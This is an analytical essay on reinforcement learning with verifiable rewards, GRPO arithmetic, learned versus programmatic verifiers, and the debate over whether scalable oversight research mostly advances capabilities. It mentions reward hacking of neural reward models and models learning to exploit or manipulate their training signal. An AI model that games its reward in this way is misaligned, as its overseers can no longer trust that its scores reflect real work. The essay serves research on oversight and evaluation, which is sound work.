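# Are rule-based answer checkers verifiers? What outcome rewards show about the capabilities charge against oversight research

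## How models are trained against checked answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes several responses to a problem, an automatic check scores each one, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring responses more likely. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts OpenAI's o1 (announced in September 2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (released in January 2025) as the first models to succeed with it. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi's (2026) survey of 58 studies, most open reasoning models (models that write out long working before they answer) now rely on this method.

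The checks are often very simple. For a mathematics problem, a short program compares the model's final number with an answer key. Whether such a program counts as a "verifier" bears on a charge that critics make against AI safety research, that work on checking the outputs of AI systems mostly makes those systems more capable. If the program is a verifier, the large gain in reasoning ability from DeepSeek's training of R1 looks like an example of what the critics describe, but if it isn't, research on verifiers seems to have contributed little to that gain.

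### Policy, reward and reward model

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is whatever chooses the next action. For a language model, the policy is the model itself. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Sampling one token after another produces a response. A *reward* is a number that scores the response. Lambert describes training as a cycle in which the model generates responses, the responses are scored, and the model's weights are changed slightly. The cycle then repeats with the changed model.

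This differs from supervised fine-tuning, in which trainers supply a worked solution and the model learns to reproduce it. Reinforcement learning needs no worked solution, but the model must sometimes produce a right answer by itself. Training then makes such responses more frequent. The need for some initial success probably explains why the method became widely used when it did. Lambert points to several signs that it became workable only with the leading models of about 2024 onwards, which already had enough ability to build on.

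Before RLVR, the reward for a language model usually came from a *reward model*, a neural network that outputs a score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses and the reward model learns to predict which kind of response they prefer. RLVR puts a fixed function in its place. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report that introduced the term, defines a function v(x, y) that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a constant α if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Training then maximizes

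v(x, y) − β · KL

where KL measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference copy, and β sets the price of moving. The Tulu team set α to 10 after pilot runs and trained on about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with checkable constraints.

Lambert, who worked on Tulu 3, recalls that the team first planned to call the method "RL with ground truth rewards". The name did not quite fit. A mathematics problem may have one true answer to compare against, but for a programming problem the trainers have a set of tests rather than a single correct answer, and thousands of different programs can pass them.

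### One training step, with numbers

DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The older standard, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses a second network, typically as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that GRPO drops this network and scores each response relative to the other responses to the same problem.

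Suppose the model writes eight responses to one problem, and three of them end in the *reference answer*, the known correct answer. The checker gives those three a reward of 1 and the other five a reward of 0. The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), or about 0.484. Each response then receives an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation

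This comes to (1 − 0.375) / 0.484, or about +1.29, for a correct response and (0 − 0.375) / 0.484, or about −0.77, for a wrong one.

The update changes the model's parameters to make the three right responses more probable, each with a weight of 1.29, and the five wrong ones less probable, each with a weight of 0.77. The upward and downward totals balance, since 3 × 1.29 and 5 × 0.77 are both about 3.87. On its next attempt at this problem or a similar one, the model is slightly more likely to write something that resembles the three right responses.

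The advantage applies to the whole response. If a correct response contains two errors that happen to cancel out, the update reinforces both errors along with everything else. When a response goes wrong only at the end, the update also makes the correct steps before the error less likely.

GRPO also limits how far one batch of responses can move the model. The algorithm tracks the ratio between a response's probability under the changing model and its probability when the model first produced it. Once that ratio leaves the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε in the direction the advantage favours, moving further does not improve the training objective. With ε at 0.2, the value in Tulu 3's PPO runs, a right response would stop contributing once it had become 20% more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives a much looser ε of 10 for the model's first stage of reinforcement learning, and warns that low values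 remove the learning signal for many tokens. A KL penalty like the one in Tulu 3 provides the remaining restraint.

How strongly a success counts depends on how rare it is within its group:

| Right responses out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.484 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
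| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

If only one of the eight responses succeeds, it gets about twice the weight of each success in the worked example. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. The formula would divide zero by zero in these cases, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator. Gupta and Joshi note that groups with identical rewards are common even when the checker makes no mistakes.

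DeepSeek ran this procedure on a large scale to train R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1 that learned by reinforcement alone. Each of the 10,400 training steps covered 32 problems with 16 responses apiece, for a total of about 5.3 million scored responses. Over the course of training, the model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The training depended on automatic scoring because no team of human graders could have kept up.

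GRPO's arithmetic is the same whether its eight rewards come from a string comparison, a compiler or a neural network. Gupta and Joshi conclude that GRPO therefore amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including wrong responses.

### Where the score comes from

A *verifier*, in the broad sense, is any procedure that judges a model's response to a problem, either to set a reward or to choose among several responses. Some verifiers are fixed programs, called *programmatic checkers*, and others are neural networks, called *learned verifiers*. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes the two by describing a programmatic test as "checked rather than predicted".

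An **answer matcher** finds the final answer in a response and compares it with the reference answer. In Lambert's example, the problem is to find the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The model works through the addition and puts 77 inside a typesetting command that draws a box. A one-line text search extracts the contents of the box, and the reward is 1 if they equal 77, regardless of the working above the box. Better matchers tidy the text first or compare the two expressions algebraically, so that 1/2 and 0.5 count as the same.

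A **unit-test suite** scores code by running it. If the task is to write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, the suite calls the function with inputs such as 0, 1 and 10 and compares the results with the correct values, 0, 1 and 55. The program usually scores 1 if it passes every test and 0 if it fails any, although some trainers give partial credit for the share of tests passed.

A **format reward** depends on layout alone. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for putting its reasoning between a pair of markers, and added this reward to the one for accuracy with equal weight. A format reward changes the advantages only while some responses still break the format. In the worked example, if each part is worth one point and all eight responses have the right layout, every reward rises by 1 and the advantages stay the same. If one of the wrong responses lacks the markers, the advantages become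 +1.13 for the right responses, −0.38 for the wrong ones in the proper layout, and −1.89 for the one without it.

Learned verifiers take more work to build. For these, researchers distinguish *outcome supervision*, which gives feedback on a solution's final result, from *process supervision*, which gives feedback on each step.

An **outcome reward model** is a network that learns from outcome supervision to estimate whether a solution is correct. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) built an early one at OpenAI, described in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution right or wrong solely by its final answer, and trained a second model to predict the probability that a solution is correct. An answer matcher therefore supplies the labels for training the verifier. But once trained, the verifier can score solutions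 to problems for which nobody has the answer, which an answer matcher cannot do. Cobbe and colleagues generated 100 solutions to each new problem and kept the one the verifier scored highest, without using the answer.

Some learned verifiers are given the reference answer. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), for example, one of the verifiers is an ordinary chat model that receives the question, the reference answer and the response, and replies yes or no.

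A **process reward model** scores every step of a solution. To train one, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, with people marking individual steps as positive, negative or neutral. The trained model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the product of these probabilities is the score for the whole solution. If five steps receive 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.97, the solution scores about 0.54, mostly because of the fourth step. The labels are expensive because no simple program can tell whether a step in the middle of an argument is sound. Some newer versions write their judgments as text. Those in *ScalePRM* (2025) judge each step correct or incorrect, then give a yes or no for the whole solution.

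An *outcome reward* is any reward that depends on the final result and not on the steps, whether a program or a network computes it. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used final-answer correctness both to select solutions for further training directly and to train an outcome reward model that then selected them. Both methods are outcome-based, but only the second involves a learned verifier. R1-Zero's training was of the first kind.

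### Oversight research and its side effects

*Oversight research*, also called scalable oversight, studies how to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily judge. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes its aim as enabling "a weaker system to reliably supervise a stronger system". Its methods include debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a weaker judge, and training models to criticize their own answers. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also places process supervision within the field, which would make the process reward model one of its products. Much of this work tries to supply an accurate reward for training on tasks too complex for people to check, as *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) explains. Developers also need an accurate reward to make models better at those tasks. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks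 and Mazeika, 2022) calls this kind of side effect a *capabilities externality*, meaning an increase in a model's general abilities that results from pursuing a safety goal. Its examples include training on human preferences, which tends to make models more capable because users prefer smarter models. The paper asks safety researchers to measure such effects and report them alongside their safety results. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) then made this complaint about oversight research in particular.

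That complaint came before R1, whose developers used no neural reward model for its reasoning tasks. It may have been about learned verifiers or about training against checks in general. If it was only about the networks that oversight researchers were building to judge solutions, it doesn't apply to R1's success with answer keys and compilers. If it was about all work on giving models a better training signal, it applies to a ten-line answer matcher as much as to a process reward model.

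## What critics said oversight research does to capabilities

The main texts making the charge date from 2022 to 2024, before R1's release. Their subjects range from human feedback to any attempt to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors.

### Safety scores that rise with ability

Hendrycks and Mazeika begin with an ordinary project in which a researcher chooses a measure of safety, such as a score on a truthfulness test, and builds a model that scores higher. The new model may be safer but otherwise much like the old one. Or it may be better at most things, including the test, and only in that case has the researcher produced a capabilities externality. The researcher can't tell the two cases apart from the safety score alone. But if general ability has also risen, the researcher no longer knows whether overall risk has fallen, because a more capable model can avoid more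 mistakes and also do more damage.

Their clearest example is human feedback. Search engines, advertising systems and translation services use feedback from people to improve, and language-model developers similarly train on people's preferences over summaries, answers and code. Hendrycks and Mazeika think this training, which some researchers describe as teaching a model human values, can amount to teaching competence. They suggest modelling more lasting values instead, such as the things people count as good in themselves. They similarly split truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (confidence that matches how often the model is right) and honesty. Raising accuracy is capabilities work, so they advise safety researchers to concentrate on calibration and honesty.

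Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest measuring the effect on capabilities with ordinary tests of ability, such as accuracy on the image-recognition test ImageNet. They apply this to anomaly detection, the task of spotting unusual inputs. More accurate image classifiers tend to detect anomalies better, so some of the progress comes from improvements in general ability. But researchers can also improve detection with little change in accuracy, and Hendrycks and Mazeika would count that as a clear gain for safety.

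Hendrycks and Mazeika did not say that capability gains are bad in themselves or that safety research produces a large share of them, and they did not discuss verifiers. But one of their replies to objections bears on the later arguments. Some researchers hold that they must advance capabilities to study the safety of advanced systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that safety researchers could rely on the rest of the field for that, since general capabilities are hardly neglected.

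### Scalable oversight as capabilities work

Ren and colleagues applied the demand for measurement to the safety field's own benchmarks, in a project that Hendrycks initiated. They used principal component analysis on the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen standard tests of knowledge and reasoning to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This combination, which accounts for about 71% of the variation in the scores, served as each model's capabilities score. They then computed the correlation between the models' ranking by this score and their ranking on each safety benchmark.

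For scalable oversight, Ren and colleagues examined two datasets that researchers often use in experiments. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, had a 77.7% correlation with the capabilities score. For QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages, the correlation was 88.8%. Both figures are high, given that the standard capability tests correlate with one another at 67.5% on average and Ren and colleagues call anything below 40% low. Results for some safety benchmarks were quite different. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's opinion, the more capable models did worse (−66.8%).

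Hard science questions unsurprisingly measure ability. GPQA was designed for studying how human experts can get truthful information from systems that know more than they do. The interesting result in such an experiment is how well the supervisor does with help, and a correlation across 26 unsupervised models doesn't measure that. The correlation would also be just as high if no oversight researcher had ever improved a model.

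Part of this reply is that researchers could agree to hold the model fixed and compare only the oversight methods. Ren and colleagues anticipate this and answer that such norms have been weak in the past, because once a benchmark becomes popular, the easiest way to raise the score is to use a better model. That seems right as a warning about incentives. It shows that a company could present a more capable model as a success for oversight, which they call "safetywashing", but it doesn't show that the research made the model more capable.

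They also claim, more strongly, that many of the methods developed for scalable oversight tend to be repackaged ways of improving general capability, with a focus on mathematics and question answering. They add that people had increasingly come to use the term "scalable oversight" for process-based feedback and better mathematical performance. They support this last point with two citations, one to *Math-Shepherd*, a paper on training step-by-step verifiers without human labels, and one to a paper on generating difficult mathematics questions with AI help. Two papers are hardly enough to establish a change in usage, though they can illustrate one. Still, this passage is the closest their paper comes to a complaint about learned verifiers.

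The same discussion describes scalable oversight as "late-stage capabilities" work. The argument is that crowdsourced human labels will stop being good enough as models improve, so developers will need a training signal better than people can supply. Anyone who works out how to produce one has removed a bottleneck in AI development, though one further ahead than those other researchers are working on.

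Ren and colleagues include this in a list of "dubious intuitive arguments", not as a finding. Hendrycks wrote the list, which has arguments on both sides. One in favor of the field is that people cannot supervise superhuman systems without scalable oversight, more or less by definition. Another against it is that other tools could do its job, such as lie detectors for AI systems or programs that look for deliberately planted flaws in code. The paper prints such lists for most of the safety areas it covers to show that arguments of this type are a poor guide and that researchers should measure instead. The measurement that follows can't test the late-stage argument, because that argument is about what future developers will need.

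*Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*, a forum post, makes a related argument in earnest. It argues that nobody should aim to build an "AI CEO", a common example in the field of a system whose decisions people would struggle to check, and that developers should keep to simpler tasks that people feel able to judge by themselves or with conventional tools. On this view, a method for supervising harder tasks mainly makes it possible to train systems that should not be built, and so it looks "mostly like capabilities research".

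In a note added to the post, the author later softened this criticism, saying that the main problem was circular reasoning in the safety argument more than the advance in capabilities. If a developer says that a system is safe because a safe AI assistant helped supervise it, someone must first have built a safe assistant. The author also saw a use for oversight methods on the simpler tasks, where developers could require both unaided people and AI-assisted people to approve a system before release.

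### What *Let's Verify Step by Step* measured

None of this includes an experiment in which an oversight method improved a system's performance. Lightman and colleagues ran one and were unusually open about the gain.

Lightman and colleagues wanted to know whether a learned verifier becomes more reliable when its training labels cover individual steps. Both of their verifiers judged solutions from the same generator, which they did not train with reinforcement learning. They trained the outcome reward model much as Cobbe and colleagues had, on 100 solutions per problem labelled by an answer check. They trained the process reward model on human step labels, which covered about a tenth as many solutions. For these, they deliberately chose many solutions that looked convincing but had wrong answers, and they used the labels only up to the first mistake.

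The test problems came from MATH, a set of competition problems that Hendrycks and others published in 2021. The generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each problem, and each verifier selected the one it scored highest. The researchers then counted how often the selected solution had the right answer. The baseline was majority voting, which takes the most common final answer and needs no trained verifier. They repeated the comparison, with 100 solutions per question, on recent school and competition examinations that the models could not have seen in training.

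| Problems | Process reward model | Outcome reward model | Majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (subset of the test problems) | 78.2% | 72.4% | 69.6% |
| AP Calculus (45 questions) | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry (60) | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics (45) | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (84) | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |

The process reward model scored highest on every test, and on MATH its lead grew with the number of solutions it could choose from. The outcome reward model beat voting by only 2.8 points on MATH and scored below it in all three AP subjects. Each AP subject has only 45 to 60 questions, so a gap of a few points may be noise, but the 11-point gap in calculus is less likely to be.

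This main comparison isn't entirely fair, because the two verifiers learned from different solutions. Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with the large process reward model in place of the human labellers. They labelled identical sets of solutions in three ways: step by step with the large model, as whole solutions with the large model, and as whole solutions with an answer check. Step labels gave the best verifier at every size of training set. Whole-solution labels from the large model also beat the answer check, apparently because an answer check counts solutions as correct even when they reach the right number by bad reasoning.

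Not all the evidence at the time supported this. Uesato and colleagues had earlier found that process and outcome supervision led to similar error rates in final answers on easier, school-level problems. Lightman and colleagues attributed the difference in results to scale. In their own data, a little process supervision also worked about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and process supervision did better only when they collected more step labels.

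They describe the result as a "negative alignment tax". An *alignment tax* is the performance a developer gives up by using a safer method, so a negative one means the safer method also performs better. They welcome this because developers under pressure to release the most capable model are more likely to adopt a safety method that makes their model more capable. *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI's announcement of the work, repeats the claim but limits it to mathematics, because nobody knew how far the result would apply to other subjects.

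"Negative alignment tax" and "capabilities externality" are largely names for the same event, but they reflect different worries. Lightman and colleagues worry that developers will ignore safety methods that reduce performance, while Hendrycks and Mazeika worry about safety research that makes systems more capable without making them correspondingly safer. Deciding between them would require knowing how much safer process supervision makes a model, which the experiments did not measure.

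Readers on a safety forum raised that objection soon after the announcement. One asked what an "aligned" chain of thought could mean when the task is to solve a math problem. Another found the safety argument plausible but noted that the experiments were about getting more capability out of a model, and that the application to safety rested on analogy. A third remarked somewhat sarcastically that better data from more laborious human feedback had produced better results.

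I think these objections are mostly fair to the experiments, but Lightman and colleagues did have an argument for the missing half.

Rewarding each step pushes a model towards reasoning that people have approved, while a model rewarded only for outcomes may learn to exploit the reward. This claim can be tested, but not by counting correct final answers.

The gain in capability was also limited, because the published comparison used the verifier only to choose among finished solutions and left the generator unchanged. OpenAI, though, introduced the work as training a model to solve problems by rewarding each correct step, which sounds like reinforcement learning on the generator. The experiment shows that a learned verifier can make the combined system more accurate. It did not test whether training the generator against that verifier would make it reason better.

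### Would others have done it anyway?

Even if a technique raises capabilities, safety researchers may not be responsible for its spread. Critics and defenders argued about this responsibility mainly in the case of RLHF, which safety researchers had helped to develop.

Paul Christiano, one of those researchers, defended the work by arguing that it had little effect on overall progress. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a reply from the AI safety company Conjecture, quotes his main points. He argued that imitation learning, in which a model copies good examples, worked nearly as well as RLHF at the time, and that as RLHF became more valuable, it also became more certain that somebody else would develop it. He also expected safety researchers' accidental contribution to progress to be a small part of the total, because they are a small fraction of the people in AI and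 are not trying to speed it up. He allowed that the details of a particular case could overturn this expectation.

Conjecture rejects the claim that others would have done the same work soon enough. It argues that few researchers work at the leading edge of machine learning and that they faced little market pressure before ChatGPT, so others might have taken years to reach an idea that seemed obvious to one person. If every safety researcher reasoned as Christiano did, their small accelerations would add up. Conjecture also argues that progress is roughly exponential in its early stages, so a small early step has large consequences later.

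This last argument is weaker than it looks. Suppose that capability doubles every year and a discovery raises it by 1%. Every later level of capability then arrives about five days sooner (365 × log₂ 1.01), whether the discovery comes early or late. The absolute gain in capability grows over time, but the lead stays at five days, and Conjecture is concerned about when AI becomes dangerous. An early discovery matters more if it adds a fixed amount of capability, which is a larger share of a weak system's total than of a strong one's, or if it makes the field grow faster, for example by attracting money.

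Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said in a reply to Christiano that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and compared ChatGPT's effect to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI. No independent laboratory had built the same training process between the two releases, which suggested to Habryka that others would not have done so immediately.

Christiano answered that other differences mattered much more. He said OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to converse with ordinary users and had made it easy for many people to try. He added that most people had not appreciated how good GPT-3 was or how far models had come since. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which seemed to have been trained without RLHF and had behaved badly in public. Other participants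 thought Microsoft had simply trained it poorly.

The disagreement between Christiano and Habryka shrank when they put numbers on it. Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, and Habryka guessed eight to sixteen. Both estimates are rough and cover the whole product, not just RLHF. They suggest that the two disagreed more about the size of the effect than about whether it existed.

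One of the critics' arguments makes oversight research look less harmful as well as less useful. A commenter on *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* argues that companies will have strong incentives to find superhuman training methods as soon as these become practical, so safety researchers should work on something else. Hendrycks and Mazeika had likewise been willing to leave capabilities to the rest of the field. But if companies will develop the methods anyway, safety researchers who get there first mainly change when the methods arrive, which is close to Christiano's defence. A critic who thinks the research does serious harm therefore has to argue that it brings the methods forward by a long time, or that it sets off something larger, as Habryka believed ChatGPT had.

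The post's author was wary of the premise for another reason. "If we don't, someone else will" can be true for a long time and then suddenly become false, when one group's refusal would have changed what the whole field considers acceptable. Nobody can easily tell in advance when that will happen.

### A narrow and a broad reading

The charge can mean that research on learned verifiers made models more capable (the *narrow reading*), or that oversight research makes them more capable by advancing training against checks of any kind (the *broad reading*). Either reading needs evidence for two claims: that the technique makes models more capable, and that oversight research brought it into use.

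| Source | Technique at issue | Closest reading | Does the technique raise capabilities? | Did safety research cause its use? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hendrycks and Mazeika | Training on human preferences | Narrow in its example, broad in its principle | Argued from what users prefer | Not addressed |
| Ren and colleagues, on current methods | Process feedback | Narrow | Asserted, with correlations for two datasets | Not addressed |
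| The late-stage argument | Any training signal better than human labels | Broad | Argued, not measured | Not addressed |
| Lightman and colleagues | Process reward models | Narrow | Measured, for choosing among solutions | Not addressed |
| *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* | Supervision of tasks people can't judge | Broad | Argued, not measured | Disputed in the comments |
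| Conjecture | RLHF | Narrow, since an RLHF reward model is a network | Assumed | Argued from weak market pressure |

The best evidence in the table falls under the narrow reading and concerns whether the technique works. The table has little evidence on causation. The only sustained argument about causation deals with RLHF, and is little help in judging who would have thought of comparing a model's final number with an answer key.

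The broad reading is also narrower than it first appears. The late-stage argument is about supervision for tasks on which human labels are no longer good enough. An answer matcher needs a reference answer, so somebody must already know the result or have a way to compute it. Training on such problems doesn't obviously require the superhuman feedback the argument is about. To apply the charge to R1's answer matching, a critic has to extend "oversight" from judging what people can't judge to checking responses in general.

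None of these works specifies whether the charge covers learned verifiers, programmatic checkers or both. Lightman and colleagues use both, with an answer check labelling the data for one of their networks, but they distinguish between outcomes and steps instead. The two readings are therefore a reconstruction, and a critic could accept either without contradicting the texts.

A defender of oversight research comes closest to drawing the distinction. In a reply to *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*, this commenter imagines a world in which developers keep training smarter systems but can fine-tune them only on tasks with "external feedback signals from the world". The commenter expects this to go badly because such systems would get steadily better at predicting and manipulating whatever the signal measures, which invites reward hacking, the exploitation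 of errors in the reward. An answer key or a test suite is roughly this kind of signal, since it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of the response. On this argument, developers are left with training on external signals when oversight research fails, so it would be odd to count that training as a product of the research.

None of the critics appears to have restated or withdrawn the charge in response to R1 and later reasoning models. More recent discussion of scalable oversight has raised a different concern, that RLVR speeds up progress in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. It may therefore help capabilities research more than alignment research, which involves more questions that are philosophical or otherwise hard to check. If that is right, better methods for judging such questions would reduce the imbalance, even if they also made models more capable.

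## The case that DeepSeek-R1 was trained without a verifier

A defender of oversight research can answer the charge, at least for R1, by saying that R1 was trained without a verifier, meaning a learned one. The critics had in mind work in which verifiers were trained networks. Cobbe and colleagues used the word that way, and Ren and colleagues complained about process-based feedback, a line of work that produced networks for scoring reasoning steps. DeepSeek instead used fixed programs to reward R1's reasoning. If this defense is right, the best-known jump in reasoning ability since the critics wrote came from a technique they weren't discussing.

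### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

R1-Zero provides the clearest evidence. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text, and skipped the supervised fine-tuning that usually precedes reinforcement learning. The reward came only from the programmatic checks for accuracy and format. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the training problems included 26,000 mathematics questions from examinations and competitions, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 15,000 logic puzzles and about 25,000 programming tasks. Each came with something a program could check responses against, such as a final answer, the correct option or a set of tests.

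After training, R1-Zero scored 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) with a single attempt per problem. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised its score to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor's. The training run cost about $202,000 at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, not counting the base model.

The reward didn't depend on the quality of the working, yet the responses grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. Accuracy on the hardest problems in the MATH dataset rose from about 55% to 90%. This suggests that at least some of the extra working was useful, though the word counts don't show that the model's checks were sound.

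GRPO also omits the network that PPO uses to estimate rewards, so no neural network scored R1-Zero's work during training. Such a network would have had to predict the final reward from a partial solution, which *DeepSeek-R1* describes as especially difficult when a model may later revise or contradict what it has written.

A learned verifier might still have influenced the result through the base model. DeepSeek acknowledges that its pretraining data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI models, and OpenAI may have used such verifiers. As a control, DeepSeek applied its method to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model released in August 2024, a month before o1. After this training, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. It can't have copied o1's reasoning, though it may have learned from other models' output.

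### Why DeepSeek turned down learned verifiers

DeepSeek says it avoided neural reward models on reasoning tasks, whether they score outcomes or steps, because it had observed that such models are open to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning. It also says that retraining them takes more computing power and complicates the process.

DeepSeek had also tried process reward models, and *DeepSeek-R1* lists three difficulties with them. The first is defining a step, because general reasoning has no natural divisions like lines of algebra. The second is judging whether each step is correct. DeepSeek found that automatic labels may be too poor, while human labels are too expensive to collect on a large scale. Third, *DeepSeek-R1* states that a model-based process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking". DeepSeek also tried tree search, using a trained value network to guide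 the model towards promising partial solutions, but couldn't train that network well enough to keep improving the model.

This account is useful because DeepSeek had every reason to use whatever worked, but it comes from one company and includes no figures. "Inevitably" is a strong word for something DeepSeek observed in its own setup. DeepSeek also warns that its failures don't show that these methods can't produce good reasoning models. It agrees that a process reward model is good at choosing the best of several finished responses, which is what Lightman and colleagues had measured, but says the benefit during reinforcement learning was too small to justify the extra computation.

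*Is PRM Necessary?* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that training on answers also teaches a model to judge steps. The researchers used ProcessBench, which tests whether models can judge the reasoning in worked mathematics solutions. The score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones. R1 scored 83.5 and QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, scored 83.7, while the best purpose-built process reward model scored 78.3. When the researchers used that process reward model to choose among the two reasoning models' own answers, it helped little and often did worse than majority voting.

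R1, unlike R1-Zero, also went through supervised fine-tuning, which complicates the comparison. Another score suggests that this matters. A 32-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate R1's written solutions, with no reinforcement learning of its own, scored 76.7, against 49.3 for an ordinary chat model of the same size and family. Much of the skill at judging steps may therefore come from learning to write out long reasoning, whether through imitation or reinforcement learning.

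Feng and colleagues have better evidence from their own reinforcement learning run on a 7-billion-parameter base model. The model's ProcessBench score rose along with its accuracy, and often rose earlier. This would mean that better problem-solving produces better verifiers, whereas the charge is that better verifiers improve problem-solving. The reasoning models still have serious limits as judges. When they graded their own solutions to difficult problems, fewer than one in ten of those they approved were correct.

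### The answer-key argument

Someone who knows no mathematics can grade a math exam with an answer key. An answer matcher does the same thing, and inventing it didn't require research on supervising advanced AI. Oversight research is about cases where there is no key and the supervisor can't tell whether a response is correct, so an answer matcher can't be used.

DeepSeek's choice of problems fits this argument. The company left mathematical proofs out of R1's reinforcement learning because their correctness is difficult to determine, and kept questions whose answer is a number, an expression or an equation. *DeepSeek-R1* also names writing as a task for which a dependable reward is hard to build. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) treats the difficulty of checking answers as a major obstacle to using R1-Zero's method beyond mathematics and programming. The method seems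 to stop being usable at about the point where oversight becomes a problem.

The claim that a comparison takes no judgement is a little too strong, though, because a simple matcher may not recognize a correct answer written in an unfamiliar form. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes several attempts to reproduce R1 whose developers used language models to check answers while preparing training data. The team that built one dataset, Bespoke-Stratos, found that a rule-based filter kept only 25% of R1's solutions to its mathematics problems, while a small OpenAI model used as the judge kept 73%. Deciding whether two answers mean the same thing, which is the main task here, takes only modest judgement, but a fixed program apparently did it badly.

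Programming fits the argument less well, because a program that nobody has written before can pass a test suite, and someone must decide what to test. For some of R1's programming data, DeepSeek had an earlier language model write programs that generated test cases. It then used people's past submissions as a kind of answer key for the tests, discarding any test that known correct submissions failed and keeping tests that known wrong ones failed.

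A harder objection is that a simple answer matcher literally fits the stated aim of oversight. *Confirmation bias* described that aim as getting a weaker system to supervise a stronger one reliably, and here a ten-line matcher trains a 671-billion-parameter model. *DeepSeek-R1* even predicts that such training will let machines surpass human ability on any task a verifier can evaluate. The defender has to reply that the matcher supervises only because a person, or some earlier computation, has already supplied the answer. That reply seems right for an answer key, but it is less convincing for checks that work without one.

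### Does feedback on every step help in principle?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, outcome supervision is not much harder statistically than process supervision. The usual argument for process supervision is that a single mark at the end of a long solution doesn't show which step went wrong. If this made learning from such marks hopelessly inefficient, R1-Zero's success would look like a special case.

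In their setting, a task has H steps and each step earns a reward. The learner has a fixed collection of n past attempts. With process supervision it sees the reward for every step, and with outcome supervision it sees only the total. Jia and colleagues give a way to turn the second kind of data into the first:

1. Take a set R of candidate rules for rewarding steps, and use half of the attempts to find the rule whose totals best match the recorded totals.
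2. Use that rule to fill in the missing step rewards for the other half.
3. Give the completed data to any algorithm that learns from step rewards.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted rule misjudges the value of a policy by no more than a constant times

H^(3/2) · √( C · log(|R| / δ) / n )

Here |R| is the number of candidate rules. C measures how well the past attempts cover the situations and choices that the new policy will encounter. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy makes some choice in some situation and how often the old policy made it. When the number of steps doubles, the learner needs eight times as many attempts to keep the same error bound. That is a large increase, but much better than a requirement that grows exponentially.

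C depends on single choices rather than whole attempts. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options at each, and the choices don't affect which situation comes next. The old policy chose at random, and the new one always takes the first option. The new policy makes each of its choices twice as often as the old one did, so C is 2. But the new policy's complete sequence appears in only about one in a million of the old policy's attempts (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), so a guarantee that depended on complete sequences would be useless.

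Jia and colleagues rule out most cases in which the fitted rule is badly wrong about individual steps but its errors cancel in the total. If attempts can reach the same situation by many routes and leave it by many others, errors before that point can't reliably cancel errors after it. Some combinations of routes would give the wrong total, and this would show up in the fitting.

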